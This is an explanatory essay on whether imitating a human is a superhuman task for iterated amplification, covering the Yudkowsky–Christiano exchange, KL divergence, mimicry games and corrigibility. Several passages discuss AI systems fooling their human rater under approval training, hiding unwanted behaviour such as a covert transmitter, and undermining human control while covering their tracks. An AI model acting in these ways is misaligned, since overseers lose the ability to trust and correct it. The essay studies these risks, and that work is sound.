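# Whether imitating a human is itself a superhuman task for iterated amplification

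## How iterated amplification uses a copy of a human

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any one person to perform or judge. The researcher Paul Christiano devised it to make a system more capable while keeping it aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what people want. A person first works on problems with help from a weak model. A new model then learns to do what the two did together, and the person repeats the process with the new model as assistant.

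In the simplest version, the new model learns by copying, and in the first round it copies a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that an exact copy of a human is harder to build than a machine that outperforms humans. If he is right, iterated amplification, which is meant to lead safely to superhuman AI, needs superhuman AI before it can begin. Christiano agreed about exact copies but replied that a poor copy is enough if it is benign, meaning it is not working toward outcomes its user does not want.

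Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which describes him on its page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* as a founding researcher of AI alignment. He wrote his objections on 16 March 2018, and MIRI (2018) published them on its blog on 19 May as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky begins by warning that he may be attacking his own misunderstanding of the scheme. Christiano answered that he largely agreed with the account of the difficulties, but not with the account of his current beliefs.

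### The loop

Call the human H and the weak starting model A[0]. Amplification is the step in which H tackles a question with the help of several copies of the current model. The resulting team is Amplify(H, A[n]), where n counts the rounds so far. Distillation is the step that trains one fast model to reproduce what the team does, and that model becomes A[n+1]. In symbols:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

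*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can compare the designs well at a glance, and waiting to see how the finished system performs takes a decade. So H splits the question into three sub-questions, asking which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each.

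In the first round, H asks three copies of A[0] these sub-questions and gets back nonsense, because A[0] has learned nothing yet. H ignores these replies and answers the transit question alone. A[1] then learns to give the answers that H gives, and this is the step that requires a copy of a human. In the second round, H asks three copies of A[1] the same sub-questions. Each replies roughly as H would after thinking briefly, and H weighs the replies and decides. A[2] learns to produce this team's answer in one step, without sub-questions. In the third round, the three helpers are copies of A[2], so each sub-answer condenses the work of H and three copies of A[1].

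If every copy were perfect and every question split three ways, the amount of human thinking behind a single answer would grow like this:

| Round | Who answers | What the new model copies | Human-sized pieces of thinking in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, with useless help from A[0] | H alone | 1 |
| 2 | H and three copies of A[1] | a team of H and three imitation humans | 4 |
| 3 | H and three copies of A[2] | a team of H and three imitation teams | 13 |
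| 4 | H and three copies of A[3] | a team of H and three larger imitation teams | 40 |

By the tenth round the figure is 29,524. The growth comes from the teams, and copying keeps it practical because each new model learns to give quickly, on its own, the answer a team would have worked out. Copying also carries mistakes forward, since whatever A[1] gets wrong about H enters the second team's answers, and A[2] then learns from those answers.

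In the scheme that Christiano and colleagues built, the steps run at the same time instead of in separate rounds, so the model trains toward a target that keeps advancing. The scheme also contains a second copy, because having a person take part in every training example would cost too much. This separate model, the "human predictor", learns to imitate how H chooses the next sub-question and combines the replies. It then stands in for H when the system generates most of its training data. The training questions must include both sub-questions and the questions people care about, because the main model has to handle both.

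Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. These results are encouraging for the loop, but they don't test whether a model can copy a person, because a hand-written program served as H. In OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from actual humans.

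Iterated amplification gets its objective from the human. According to Christiano and colleagues, the objective is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies. When H decides that a cheaper system is better than a faster one, that decision is the only source of the value judgment. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improves by a similar loop, in which a search procedure finds better moves than the network would find alone and the network learns to predict them. But AlphaZero's training also relies on the rules of the game, which determine who won. Iterated amplification has no external standard like this, so nothing outside the loop corrects the copies of H if they drift.

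### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

Distillation can work in two ways. Imitation trains the model to give the answer the team would give. With reward, the team scores the model's answers, and training pushes the model toward higher-scoring ones. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the resulting schemes imitative amplification and approval-based amplification, and shows that they tend toward different results.

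With unlimited training, data and model size, imitation converges on a huge tree of humans consulting other humans, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Every part of the tree is a person, so its direction comes entirely from people the designers chose and can instruct. Hubinger does not take this as proof of safety, because these people could together carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. But the system to be analysed is at least a human institution, though a strange one.

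Training on approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of a human who consults an older model, which was trained the same way. These models can be almost anything that wins approval. In the transit example, a model trained on ratings might learn to give a confident cost estimate with a neat breakdown because it rates better than an honest one with wide margins. Hubinger notes that this training directly rewards fooling H, and that an idea can earn high approval long before anyone finds out it is worthless.

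Training on reward still has advantages. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model trained on judgments may learn faster and may find arguments that no human would have thought of. Christiano and colleagues used prediction in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would learn a reward from the team and then maximize it. Yudkowsky's objection about exact copies therefore applies most strongly to the imitation version of the scheme, whose safety is easiest to explain.

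Whether training by reward differs from imitation depends on what the score measures. Hubinger points out that if H first decides what answer H would have given, and then scores the model's answer by how close it is, training by reward leads to the same all-human tree as imitation. If H instead scores answers by quality, the model can be rewarded for any answer that looks good to H.

In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that much of ordinary machine learning already consisted of imitation, with image recognition systems copying the people who labelled the images and translation systems copying translators. He named reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as the main exception. Reinforcement learning has since become central. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes that developers now use it to make AI agents collect all the reward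 they can, and he thinks this could lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward.

### What an exact copy would secure

Yudkowsky is a critic of the scheme, but he called exact imitation its central interesting idea. An exact copy of a human here means a system whose behaviour no test could tell from the original's in any situation. He granted that such a copy, if someone could build it, would have exactly the same alignment properties as the person copied. He was willing to say that some people, Christiano among them, are reasonably aligned, and that he would be more or less content to see such a person hold "the keys to the universe" for a while. However, a copy of a careless or vindictive person would share those flaws.

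What Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem illustrates what this would be worth. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. This property, X, is easy to check. The developer can run the program on many scrambled cubes, see whether it solves them, and count the moves. Because the check is automatic, it can also serve as the training signal. Now suppose the AI delivers a program that solves the cube quickly every time, but also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that makes the hardware emit mobile phone signals. The program passes every test for X, and the developer has no reason to look for this hidden extra behavior, Y.

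The developer wanted a program optimized only for solving cubes. Nobody knows how to write a test for that, since the list of possible Ys is endless and a clever optimizer can choose one that its inspectors have never imagined. Yudkowsky concluded that this puts careful teams at a competitive disadvantage, because they have to solve a new research problem first, while a team that does not care about safety can just train on the test for X.

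Christiano described the mechanism a little differently. In his terms, reward training optimizes the agent only for X, but optimizing hard for X is liable to produce an agent that itself optimizes for Y, and the agent's actions then serve both X and Y. This difference matters later because it means looking for danger in the process inside the model that produced the output, rather than in the finished output.

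An exact copy avoids the problem without anyone having to list the Ys, because its outputs have the same properties as the human's and no others. If you ask a decent programmer for a cube solver, the result may be slow or full of bugs, but it will not contain a covert transmitter, because the programmer did not want to put one there. An exact copy of that programmer would produce the same bugs at the same rates, and hidden transmitters just as rarely. Both men agreed on this, but Christiano added that he did not find perfect imitation plausible and had never meant to rely on it.

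Yudkowsky also doubts that a large team of trustworthy people, each seeing only a fragment of the work, is itself trustworthy or even very clever. This objection is about amplification, so it would remain even if distillation produced exact copies.

### Measuring how close a copy is

A person asked the same question twice may give different answers, so a copy has to give each possible reply with the same probability that the person would. In machine learning, log loss measures how well a predictor matches these probabilities. If the predictor assigned probability q to the event that happened, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits. The loss is 0 bits if it assigned the event a probability of 1, 1 bit if it assigned 1/2, and infinite if it assigned 0.

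Suppose a person asked to name a digit from 0 to 9 says 7 with probability 0.3 and each of the other nine digits with probability about 0.078. A perfect copy assigns the same probabilities. Its log loss is 1.74 bits when the person says 7 and 3.68 bits otherwise, for an average of about 3.10 bits. This average is the lowest any predictor can achieve, and it is well above zero because the person is unpredictable. A predictor with no information about the person, which gives every digit a probability of 0.1, has a log loss of 3.32 bits each time.

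The gap between the two, 0.22 bits, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence): the extra log loss that a predictor pays, on average, for using its own probabilities q when the true ones are p. The general formula is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer x. It equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so an exact copy is one whose KL divergence from the person is zero in every situation.

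A predictor that has noticed the person's fondness for 7 but exaggerates it, giving 7 a probability of 0.9, scores about 4.59 bits on average. This is much worse than the uniform guesser, which knows nothing about the person. Small gaps also add up, so over a hundred independent answers the uniform guesser falls about 22 bits behind the perfect copy, which corresponds to odds of several million to one against the guesser.

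But KL divergence is an average, so rare errors can add very little to it. Suppose an imitator matches the person perfectly, except that once in a thousand answers it says something the person never would. Its KL divergence is about 0.0014 bits, roughly 150 times smaller than the uniform guesser's, which makes it by far the better copy by this measure. Yet that one answer in a thousand could be the program with the transmitter in it, while the guesser's only fault is that it doesn't know the digits.

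The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is therefore about two questions. The first is how hard it is to build an exact copy of a human, compared with building a machine that surpasses one. The second is how much of the safety expected from an exact copy remains if machine learning can produce only inexact ones.

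## The case that exact imitation demands superhuman ability

Honinbo Shusaku was one of the strongest Go players in nineteenth-century Japan. A program can beat him with any moves that win. But to imitate him so well that a scholar of his games cannot tell the difference, it must find the move he would have made in every position, including moves that a stronger player would reject. In his 2018 objections, Yudkowsky took it as obvious that the imitator is harder to build than the winner. He thought that, in general, copying something exactly is harder than outdoing it.

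His other example was a pocket calculator. People are far more intelligent than calculators, but nobody can imitate one without pencil and paper. To do it unaided, a person would need all the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion about machines that imitate people. In a Turing test, a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He argued that a machine that passed a strong version of this test would probably be smarter than any human on Earth, because it would need every human ability on top of its own. But he allowed that the machine needs only the abilities a judge could bring out before the test ends. In the version of iterated amplification he had heard about, the human works for at most a day, so the copy would need only the abilities a person can show in a day.

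An exact copy must also be free of subtle flaws that a human judge would miss. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI that can learn such a copy must be able to consider whole human brains, or equivalent systems, as possible explanations of the behaviour in its data. He saw no way for such an AI to be less than superintelligent.

Yudkowsky thinks that choosing a less able person to copy would not help much. If the copies are of people with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day, and they must stay intelligent and well-meaning even as parts of a huge, strange bureaucracy, then the AI that learns to produce them must be able to reason about systems roughly as complex as those people. The loop also soon requires copying more than one person. By the fourth round of the transit example, the new model has to copy a team whose answer contains 40 human-sized pieces of thinking. If he is right, developers need a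 superintelligence before the first round, must find some way to trust it as an imitator, and may see other dangerous AI arrive while they wait.

### Writing a line and predicting it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, applied this thinking to language models. GPTs, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are first trained to lower their log loss when predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was responding to many people's conclusion that such a model could never become smarter than the people who wrote the text.

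His simplest example is a list in which each line gives a product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. To produce the line "8633, 89, 97", the writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them once and write down the result. A predictor that has read only "8633" must work backwards. If it tries the primes in order, it fails 23 times before it reaches 89. A predictor that cannot factor, but has noticed that the list uses two-digit primes, has 21 candidates for the first prime. If it treats them as equally likely, its log loss on that prime is about 4.4 bits. A predictor that can factor has almost no loss. Training on log loss therefore rewards the ability to factor, although the writer never factored anything.

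With primes of several hundred digits, the difference becomes enormous. A computer still multiplies them instantly, but RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to recover them from the product.

Hash functions give a similar example. A hash function turns any text into a short, random-looking string that is easy to compute but extremely hard to turn back into the text. Someone writing a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the phrase that produced it, only has to run the function. A model predicting the page sees each hash before its phrase, so it would have to break the function to predict the phrase.

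Predicting ordinary text perfectly can require superhuman ability. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, and a news story records what happened that day, so a perfect predictor would have to foresee those events. People also spend hours or days writing a text that a model has to predict in one quick pass per token.

In Yudkowsky's last example, somebody asks you to make up random words and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything you have ever posted on social media, and assigns a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. Its log loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a predictor that spread its probability evenly over a million possible nonsense words. The mind could also play you convincingly, as an actress plays a character, but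 that would not mean it was only as smart as you. Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPTs train on is "harder than being an actual human".

A 2022 experiment supports the narrower claim that being human is not enough to predict text well. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people, some of them staff and advisers of the AI safety group Redwood Research, read the openings of random web pages and guessed each next token. Their 18,530 guesses were right 29% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the same data. A much smaller model with 125 million parameters beat every player except one, who had made only 70 guesses. Practice seemed to help little, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%. In a second test, which asked for probabilities, people did worse than even a two-layer toy model,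 though probably in part because people are bad at stating probabilities.

But these small models were far from superintelligent, and they wrote less coherently than the people they beat. The experimenters explained that a predictor must spend capacity on everything that helps it guess the next token, including sentence structure and word choice, while a writer needs only one reasonable continuation. A system can therefore be superhuman at predicting what people write and still be worse than them at nearly everything else.

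### Three tasks that go by the name of imitation

Yudkowsky's examples mix three tasks. The first is to pass as human, which means producing text that a judge accepts as written by a person. The second is to match a particular person, which means giving each possible answer the same probability that this person would, with the same memories and circumstances. The third is to predict a person, which means assigning those probabilities while knowing less than the person does.

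The made-up words show how much these tasks differ. An imitator can pass as human by saying any nonsense word, but to match you it must invent words the way you do, saying "mongo" as often as you would, which may be almost never. It does not have to guess what you said on a particular occasion. Only an outside predictor has to reach 20% from your social media history.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to this example in a comment on the post. He thought that a mind this good at the task would be far beyond superintelligence, and that a mind with limited resources would not waste them modelling random-looking strings. He added that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it, but predicting someone's random errors is more like predicting lottery numbers. If your choice of "mongo" really was random, no predictor could reach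 20%, however intelligent it was.

Matching a person does not require more intelligence than the person has. A complete simulation of H's brain that started in the same state and received the same inputs would give each answer as often as H would, and it would be exactly as clever as H. Similarly, an exact copy of Shusaku would play no better than Shusaku. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's calculator example, because a second calculator of the same model imitates the first one perfectly and has no intelligence. An imitator needs the target's abilities "in addition to" its own only if it starts out as a different kind of mind.

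An exact copy of a human need not be superhuman, but Yudkowsky's stronger point is about the AI that has to find the copy. Nobody can scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate it, so machine learning would have to find an equivalent from records of what the person did, which means predicting the person from outside.

Yudkowsky's step from "can represent a human brain" to "is a superintelligence" is too quick. Natural selection produced human brains without understanding them, and training a neural network is also a mechanical search. Training a network flexible enough to contain the equivalent of a brain therefore does not require anything smarter than a brain. However, developers who could train such a network could probably also train other systems of similar power that need not resemble humans, which is enough to support much of Yudkowsky's worry.

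The hash example also depends on whether the task is prediction or imitation. An imitator that writes its own page can choose a phrase first, compute the hash, and then write the hash followed by the phrase. Every pair will match, and the imitator never has to reverse a hash. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that a GPT would not learn to do this. Training scores the model on hashes that other people computed, so a model that cannot reverse them does best by treating the hash as random characters and the phrase as unrelated text. When the model then writes its own page, its pairs don't match, so the training that improved its predictions has made it worse at imitating this kind of page.

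Christiano added that continuing someone else's text in a way that looks human is harder still. If the page already shows a hash, a judge who can compute hashes will reject every phrase except the one that produces it, so even passing as human requires breaking the hash function. This applies to iterated amplification because the model always responds to a question it did not write.

### What the person's notes are worth

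How much harder it is to predict a person from outside depends on what the person knows and the imitator doesn't. Let x be the question, and let s be everything the person brings to it, such as memories, notes and recent reading. Let t be the record that the imitator has to work from. If t matters only as a clue to s, the best probability the imitator can give to an answer y is

P(y | x, t) = Σ P(s | x, t) · P(y | x, s)

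where the sum runs over everything the person might know. The term P(y | x, s) is the person's own behaviour, and a brain copy needs nothing else. The term P(s | x, t) is detective work about what the person knows, which the person never has to do. Yudkowsky thought that working out exactly who is talking, in the detail needed to predict "mongo", is noticeably harder than saying "mongo". A real model need not work in two steps like this, and both he and Christiano doubted that GPTs do. The formula gives the right answer however a model reaches it.

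Suppose H has to say which of two transit designs costs more, a tunnel or a bridge, and has read the engineers' estimate that morning. H names the design that the estimate gives as more expensive 95% of the time and slips up otherwise. Suppose also that such estimates come out either way equally often. An imitator then does as follows, depending on what it has read:

| What the imitator has | Probability it gives to H's likelier answer | Average log loss | Extra loss compared with a copy of H's brain |
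|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the estimate | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.71 bits |
| An early draft, which agrees with the estimate 80% of the time | 0.77 | 0.78 bits | 0.49 bits |
| The estimate itself | 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

Intelligence can partly replace the missing document. If an imitator without the draft could correctly infer the engineers' conclusion from public data 80% of the time, it would also reach 0.78 bits. To reach 0.29 bits this way, it would have to redo the engineers' work without ever being wrong. H only had to read a page, and an imitator that has the estimate only needs to read as well as H does.

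Restatements of Yudkowsky's argument depend on the same difference in information. Posts on the discussion forum LessWrong still cite his, including *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* (May 2026). A 2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, retells an example it credits to Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case histories of patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, which the doctor records. To predict the word "fever" reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease. The doctor needed only a thermometer, and a model given the reading would not need the theory either.

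The prime numbers become easy too if the imitator can see the writer's scrap paper. Once it knows that the writer chose 89 and 97, it can predict 8,633 with one multiplication and no factoring. Putting the primes first in the text has the same effect. If the line ran "89, 97, 8633", no predictor could know which primes were coming, but the product would be easy to predict. This order doesn't change the total log loss of a predictor with unlimited computing power, but it helps a limited predictor, which now sees the primes before it has to predict their product.

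Designers of iterated amplification decide what H sees during a session, so they can record every question, document and sub-answer, along with H's notes, and give all of it to the model. The model still lacks whatever H knew before the session.

That part is hard to recover from text because people tend to leave out what their listeners already know. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models this by letting context, including facts outside the text such as who the speakers are, shape both what speakers mean and how they say it. A transcript therefore often omits the facts that would explain it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which the hidden context is "friends in a bar". A predictor given this context will favour words like "beer" and "wine", while one given only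 the last few words might just as easily predict a three-course menu.

Some of what H knows may have left no trace. If no record mentions the name of H's childhood neighbour, even a superintelligence cannot deduce it, and a judge who knows the name can expose the copy by asking for it. An exact copy made from records alone may therefore be impossible even with superhuman ability.

Researchers could measure how much a given set of H's notes helps a model predict H's answers. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, describes a benchmark that hides part of a technical paper and asks a model to write a short forecast of it. A separate model then assigns a probability to the hidden text with and without the forecast, and the improvement shows how much information the forecast carried. As a control, Ranard replaces the forecast with recent text from the paper.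 The same comparison would work with H's notes in place of the forecast and H's answers in place of the hidden text.

### Difficulty depends on the standard

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's post on the day it appeared. He agreed that perfect text prediction is much harder than being a human, and that training toward it could produce wildly superhuman systems. But a model can keep improving at this task almost indefinitely, and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was nowhere near the limit, so calling the task hard meant little to him. He thought predicting text as well as GPT-4 did was probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it.

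He illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But anyone who picks moves at random wins a third of the time. If a trained system also wins a third of the time, you can't judge how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play.

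Kulveit took the objection further in the comments under the post, calling the comparison between predicting text and being human a "type error", meaning that it compares two different kinds of thing. Human brains also learn by predicting, constantly anticipating what the senses will report. Scott Alexander draws the same parallel in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, though he calls it close but not exact. Kulveit argued that, with unlimited resources, predicting what reaches the eye is as hard as predicting the internet, because either task could require understanding everything.

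According to Kulveit, tasks can be compared only when each has a required level of performance. Predicting visual input well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. But if the standard for text is GPT-4's actual performance, neither task is clearly harder, because humans and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but this doesn't make the phone more intelligent. A hard assignment doesn't make anyone smarter either. As an example, Kulveit invited his readers to settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within five minutes for a million dollars, and doubted that this would improve their minds.

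Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the narrower claim that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task. He was answering people who believed that a model trained on human text could not become smarter than that text. He agreed that perfect text prediction is not harder in principle than perfect performance on the tasks humans evolved to solve. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, another reader explained the disputed sentence as a comparison with the level that humans actually reach. In that sense, chess and calculating the digits of pi are also harder than being human, because there is always room to do better. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading. Kulveit accepted the conclusion about models and text, but still thought that the step about task difficulty did not support it.

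On this reading, the 2023 argument shows that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human level, but not how capable a model must be to imitate a person well enough for some purpose. Christiano thought AI would transform the world well before reaching the limit. Until then, he said, it is an empirical question how much of a model's ability comes from copying the steps of human reasoning, and how much the model needed beforehand to predict those steps.

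Exact imitation is the strictest possible standard. It requires the KL divergence to be zero in every situation, so rare and difficult questions count as much as common ones. Suppose H keeps two 300-digit primes on a slip of paper and somebody asks for the factors of their product. H reads them off the slip, while a copy without the slip has to factor a number of about 600 digits. A lower standard could allow the copy to get this question wrong. But then someone has to say how low the standard may be and how capable a model must be to meet it, and Yudkowsky's examples of Shusaku, the primes and "mongo" don't help with either question.

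## Christiano's reply that a poor copy is enough if it is benign

Christiano replied "Totally agree" to Yudkowsky's argument about the strong Turing test, and accepted that he therefore needed another answer to the X-and-only-X problem. He had turned against exact copying earlier, because machines and people are good at different things. A machine can be well ahead of a person in most respects and still be unable to do a task the way the person does it.

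He explained this in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital about the simplest kind of imitator, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thought the idea was better than it looks. A person can operate a robot by remote control to produce examples in the right format, even though no person is ever in the robot's situation. If the person is bad at the task, the machine can instead imitate a person with AI help, which is the idea behind amplification. Such an imitator is attractive because it never does anything you wouldn't do, so it won't try to take over the world unless you would. But this holds only if the machine succeeds in copying you, and Christiano expected most realistic machines to fall short in any rich domain.

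### The robot that learns to fail

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work that fast, but it can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or let the pile collapse in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would choose the slow method. But the person never stacks slowly, so a robot that does this never does what the person does. A robot that always fails at least matches the person's failures:

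| What the robot does | Chance that robot and person do the same thing in a trial | KL divergence from robot to person |
|---|---|---|
| Always lets the pile collapse | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise lets it collapse | 0.25% | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite |

The last column averages over the robot's actions, based on how probable each one is for the person. The person fails one time in twenty, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of log₂(20), or 4.3 bits. The person has zero probability of stacking slowly, so a robot with even a small chance of doing so has infinite divergence. By both measures, the robot that always fails is the best mimic.

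The direction of the divergence matters. Log loss corresponds to the opposite direction, which averages over what the person does and measures how probable the robot made it. The person usually stacks in three seconds, which the robot can never do, so the divergence is infinite whatever else the robot does, and log loss can't rank the options. If the robot could manage a fast stack by luck once in a thousand trials, the divergence would be finite. A robot that failed in all its other trials would then score 9.2 bits, and one that failed in only 5% of trials and otherwise stacked slowly would score 9.4. The robot that fails more still scores slightly better, because the person never stacks slowly and so probability placed on slow stacking does nothing to lower the divergence.

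Christiano added that constant failure also makes the robot hardest to tell from the person. For a judge who sees a single trial, though, a robot that always fails is exactly as hard to tell from the person as one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials. An ideal judge would be right about either robot 97.5% of the time, so the comparison still doesn't favour the useful one.

The AI researcher Michael Cohen did not think the example was a serious problem for imitation. He argued that an imitator trained to predict the person as well as possible will learn to do as much of what the person does as it can, though it may fail if it has seen too few examples or predicts badly. He thought that people who complain that it should have solved the task in its own way are just wishing for a safe and more capable kind of AI.

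Cohen's reply works better for text than for robots, because a language model can print anything H writes, whereas the robot can't stack in three seconds. But the model may be unable to work out which answer to print. Suppose H works out 47 × 86 on paper and records only the result, 4,042. A model that can multiply such numbers only by writing out the steps could get the answer that way, much as the robot could stack slowly. But H's records contain no steps, so the model scores best by giving a plausible four-digit number straight away, which is usually wrong.

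Christiano later said that he had mostly been thinking about copies of an amplified team. In that case the mismatch is part of the design, because the new model must produce in one step an answer that took the team many steps.

The designers could tell the robot to ignore time and copy only how often the person succeeds. A slow robot that stacked successfully in 95% of trials would then be a perfect match. But choosing what to ignore requires knowing what the person was trying to achieve, and Christiano saw no easy and principled way to do this in general. The obvious fallback is to maximize a measure such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. He called this sensible, but it brings back some of the problems of training by reward, so he also looked for a way to repair imitation.

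### Meeting the machine halfway

His repair was to have the person change too. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano describes a game with three players: Hugh, a human, Arthur, the AI system that is learning the task, and Eva, a second AI system that acts as judge. It extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations of real data and another tries to spot them. A round goes like this:

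1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task. Hugh must complete it, but within that limit he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
2. Arthur is told nothing about the purpose of the task and tries only to make its work look like Hugh's.
3. Eva examines both results and guesses which is Hugh's. A correct guess earns Eva a point and costs Arthur one, and a wrong guess does the reverse.
4. The players adjust and repeat until one of them is stuck.

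In the block-stacking example, Eva would first learn that the fast stacker is human. Hugh would respond by taking ten seconds, so Eva could no longer identify him by his speed. She could still identify Arthur whenever a pile collapsed, since Hugh always succeeds. Arthur's best option would be to stack the blocks slowly, which is the useful behaviour that plain mimicry ruled out.

Christiano thought the game was safe because the two AI systems in it, Arthur and Eva, are trained only to score points in a guessing game, not to bring anything about in the world. Only Hugh is trying to get the task done. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute that action to Arthur, because Hugh would hardly ever take one. Arthur therefore has an incentive to avoid such actions.

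The game can teach Arthur only what Christiano called the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's, meaning tasks that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. This can be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a companion post on Arbital, Christiano compares the game with a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a reward function that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, then trains the learner to score well on it. Christiano imagines a video game in which the expert sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The algorithm may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The learner then chases stars it can never get and finishes with very few points,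 although it could have matched the expert's score by other means. In Christiano's version, the expert looks at the rule, stops collecting stars and keeps scoring in other ways, so Eva has to find a different rule.

This works only if Hugh can find out what Eva is looking for. If Eva uses a simple rule, he can read it directly, but if Eva uses a large neural network, he would need explanations or many attempts with feedback. Hugh may also find it hard to move through the game world as the program does, so Christiano suggested giving him AI assistants, such as an avatar that he steers by naming the next point to move to.

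Cohen objected that the game seems to combine the weaknesses of imitation and training by reward, or at least does no better than plain imitation. He is right that it gives Arthur no new abilities, and Hugh has to give up some of his own. But the game can change which of Arthur's abilities the training brings out, because the robot was able to stack slowly from the start. The drawback is that amplification then has to build on a weaker base. Christiano was less certain that this would work than he was about training on approval.

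In the same discussion of the 2004 algorithm, Christiano wrote that the key problem with mimicry is that imitation is often harder to learn than another way of reaching the goal. This is close to Yudkowsky's later point about Shusaku. Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano expected the problem to get neither much harder nor much easier as AI improved, and he thought researchers were already dealing with it by choosing tasks and demonstrations that their systems could imitate.

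### What benign means

By the 2018 exchange, Christiano was asking only whether a model is benign, and no longer how closely it resembles H. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) described a benign agent as one that optimizes in accordance with our preferences. Elsewhere he defined malign, the opposite, as actively optimizing for something bad.

Whether a system is benign depends on its aims, not its skill. In the transit example, a model that confuses millions with billions can be benign, while a model that inflates the cost of tunnels because it has come to favour bridges is malign, even if all its other figures are excellent. Christiano's own example was a window, which is benign but won't protect you from seeing something that drives you mad.

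Being benign therefore guarantees less than being safe, and Christiano accepted that a benign AI could blow up the world through incompetence. In February 2018 he compared benign failures to security holes, which may cause erratic behaviour or let an attacker in, and said it was probably neither possible nor necessary to eliminate them all. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to the wrong goal. He thought such failures were less likely, and that developers might be able to prevent them even in the worst case.

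The line between the two is not always clear. He gave the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches through every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will tend to find strategies that exploit the error, and the system will competently pursue something nobody wanted. A copy can safely be worse than H at arithmetic, but a small error about what H wants can be dangerous if the copy also searches hard for ways to achieve it.

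Christiano's answer was corrigibility, a term he used broadly for the properties of a system that helps people stay informed, correct its mistakes and remain in control. He thought a system could have these properties without a precise model of human values. For example, it needs to know very little about people to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press its off button. *Act based agents*, another of his posts on Arbital, similarly argues that an imitator needs only a very rough model of a human to tell that the human would not kill the user.

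He also argued that corrigibility could repair itself. A system that has learned its overseer's preferences only approximately can still infer that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so it has a reason to help correct it and to build successors that will also help. He compared this to a ravine whose sides lead back to the bottom, rather than a balance beam that a system falls off after one wrong step. In *Corrigibility* he wrote that he should have argued for keeping systems corrigible rather than benign.

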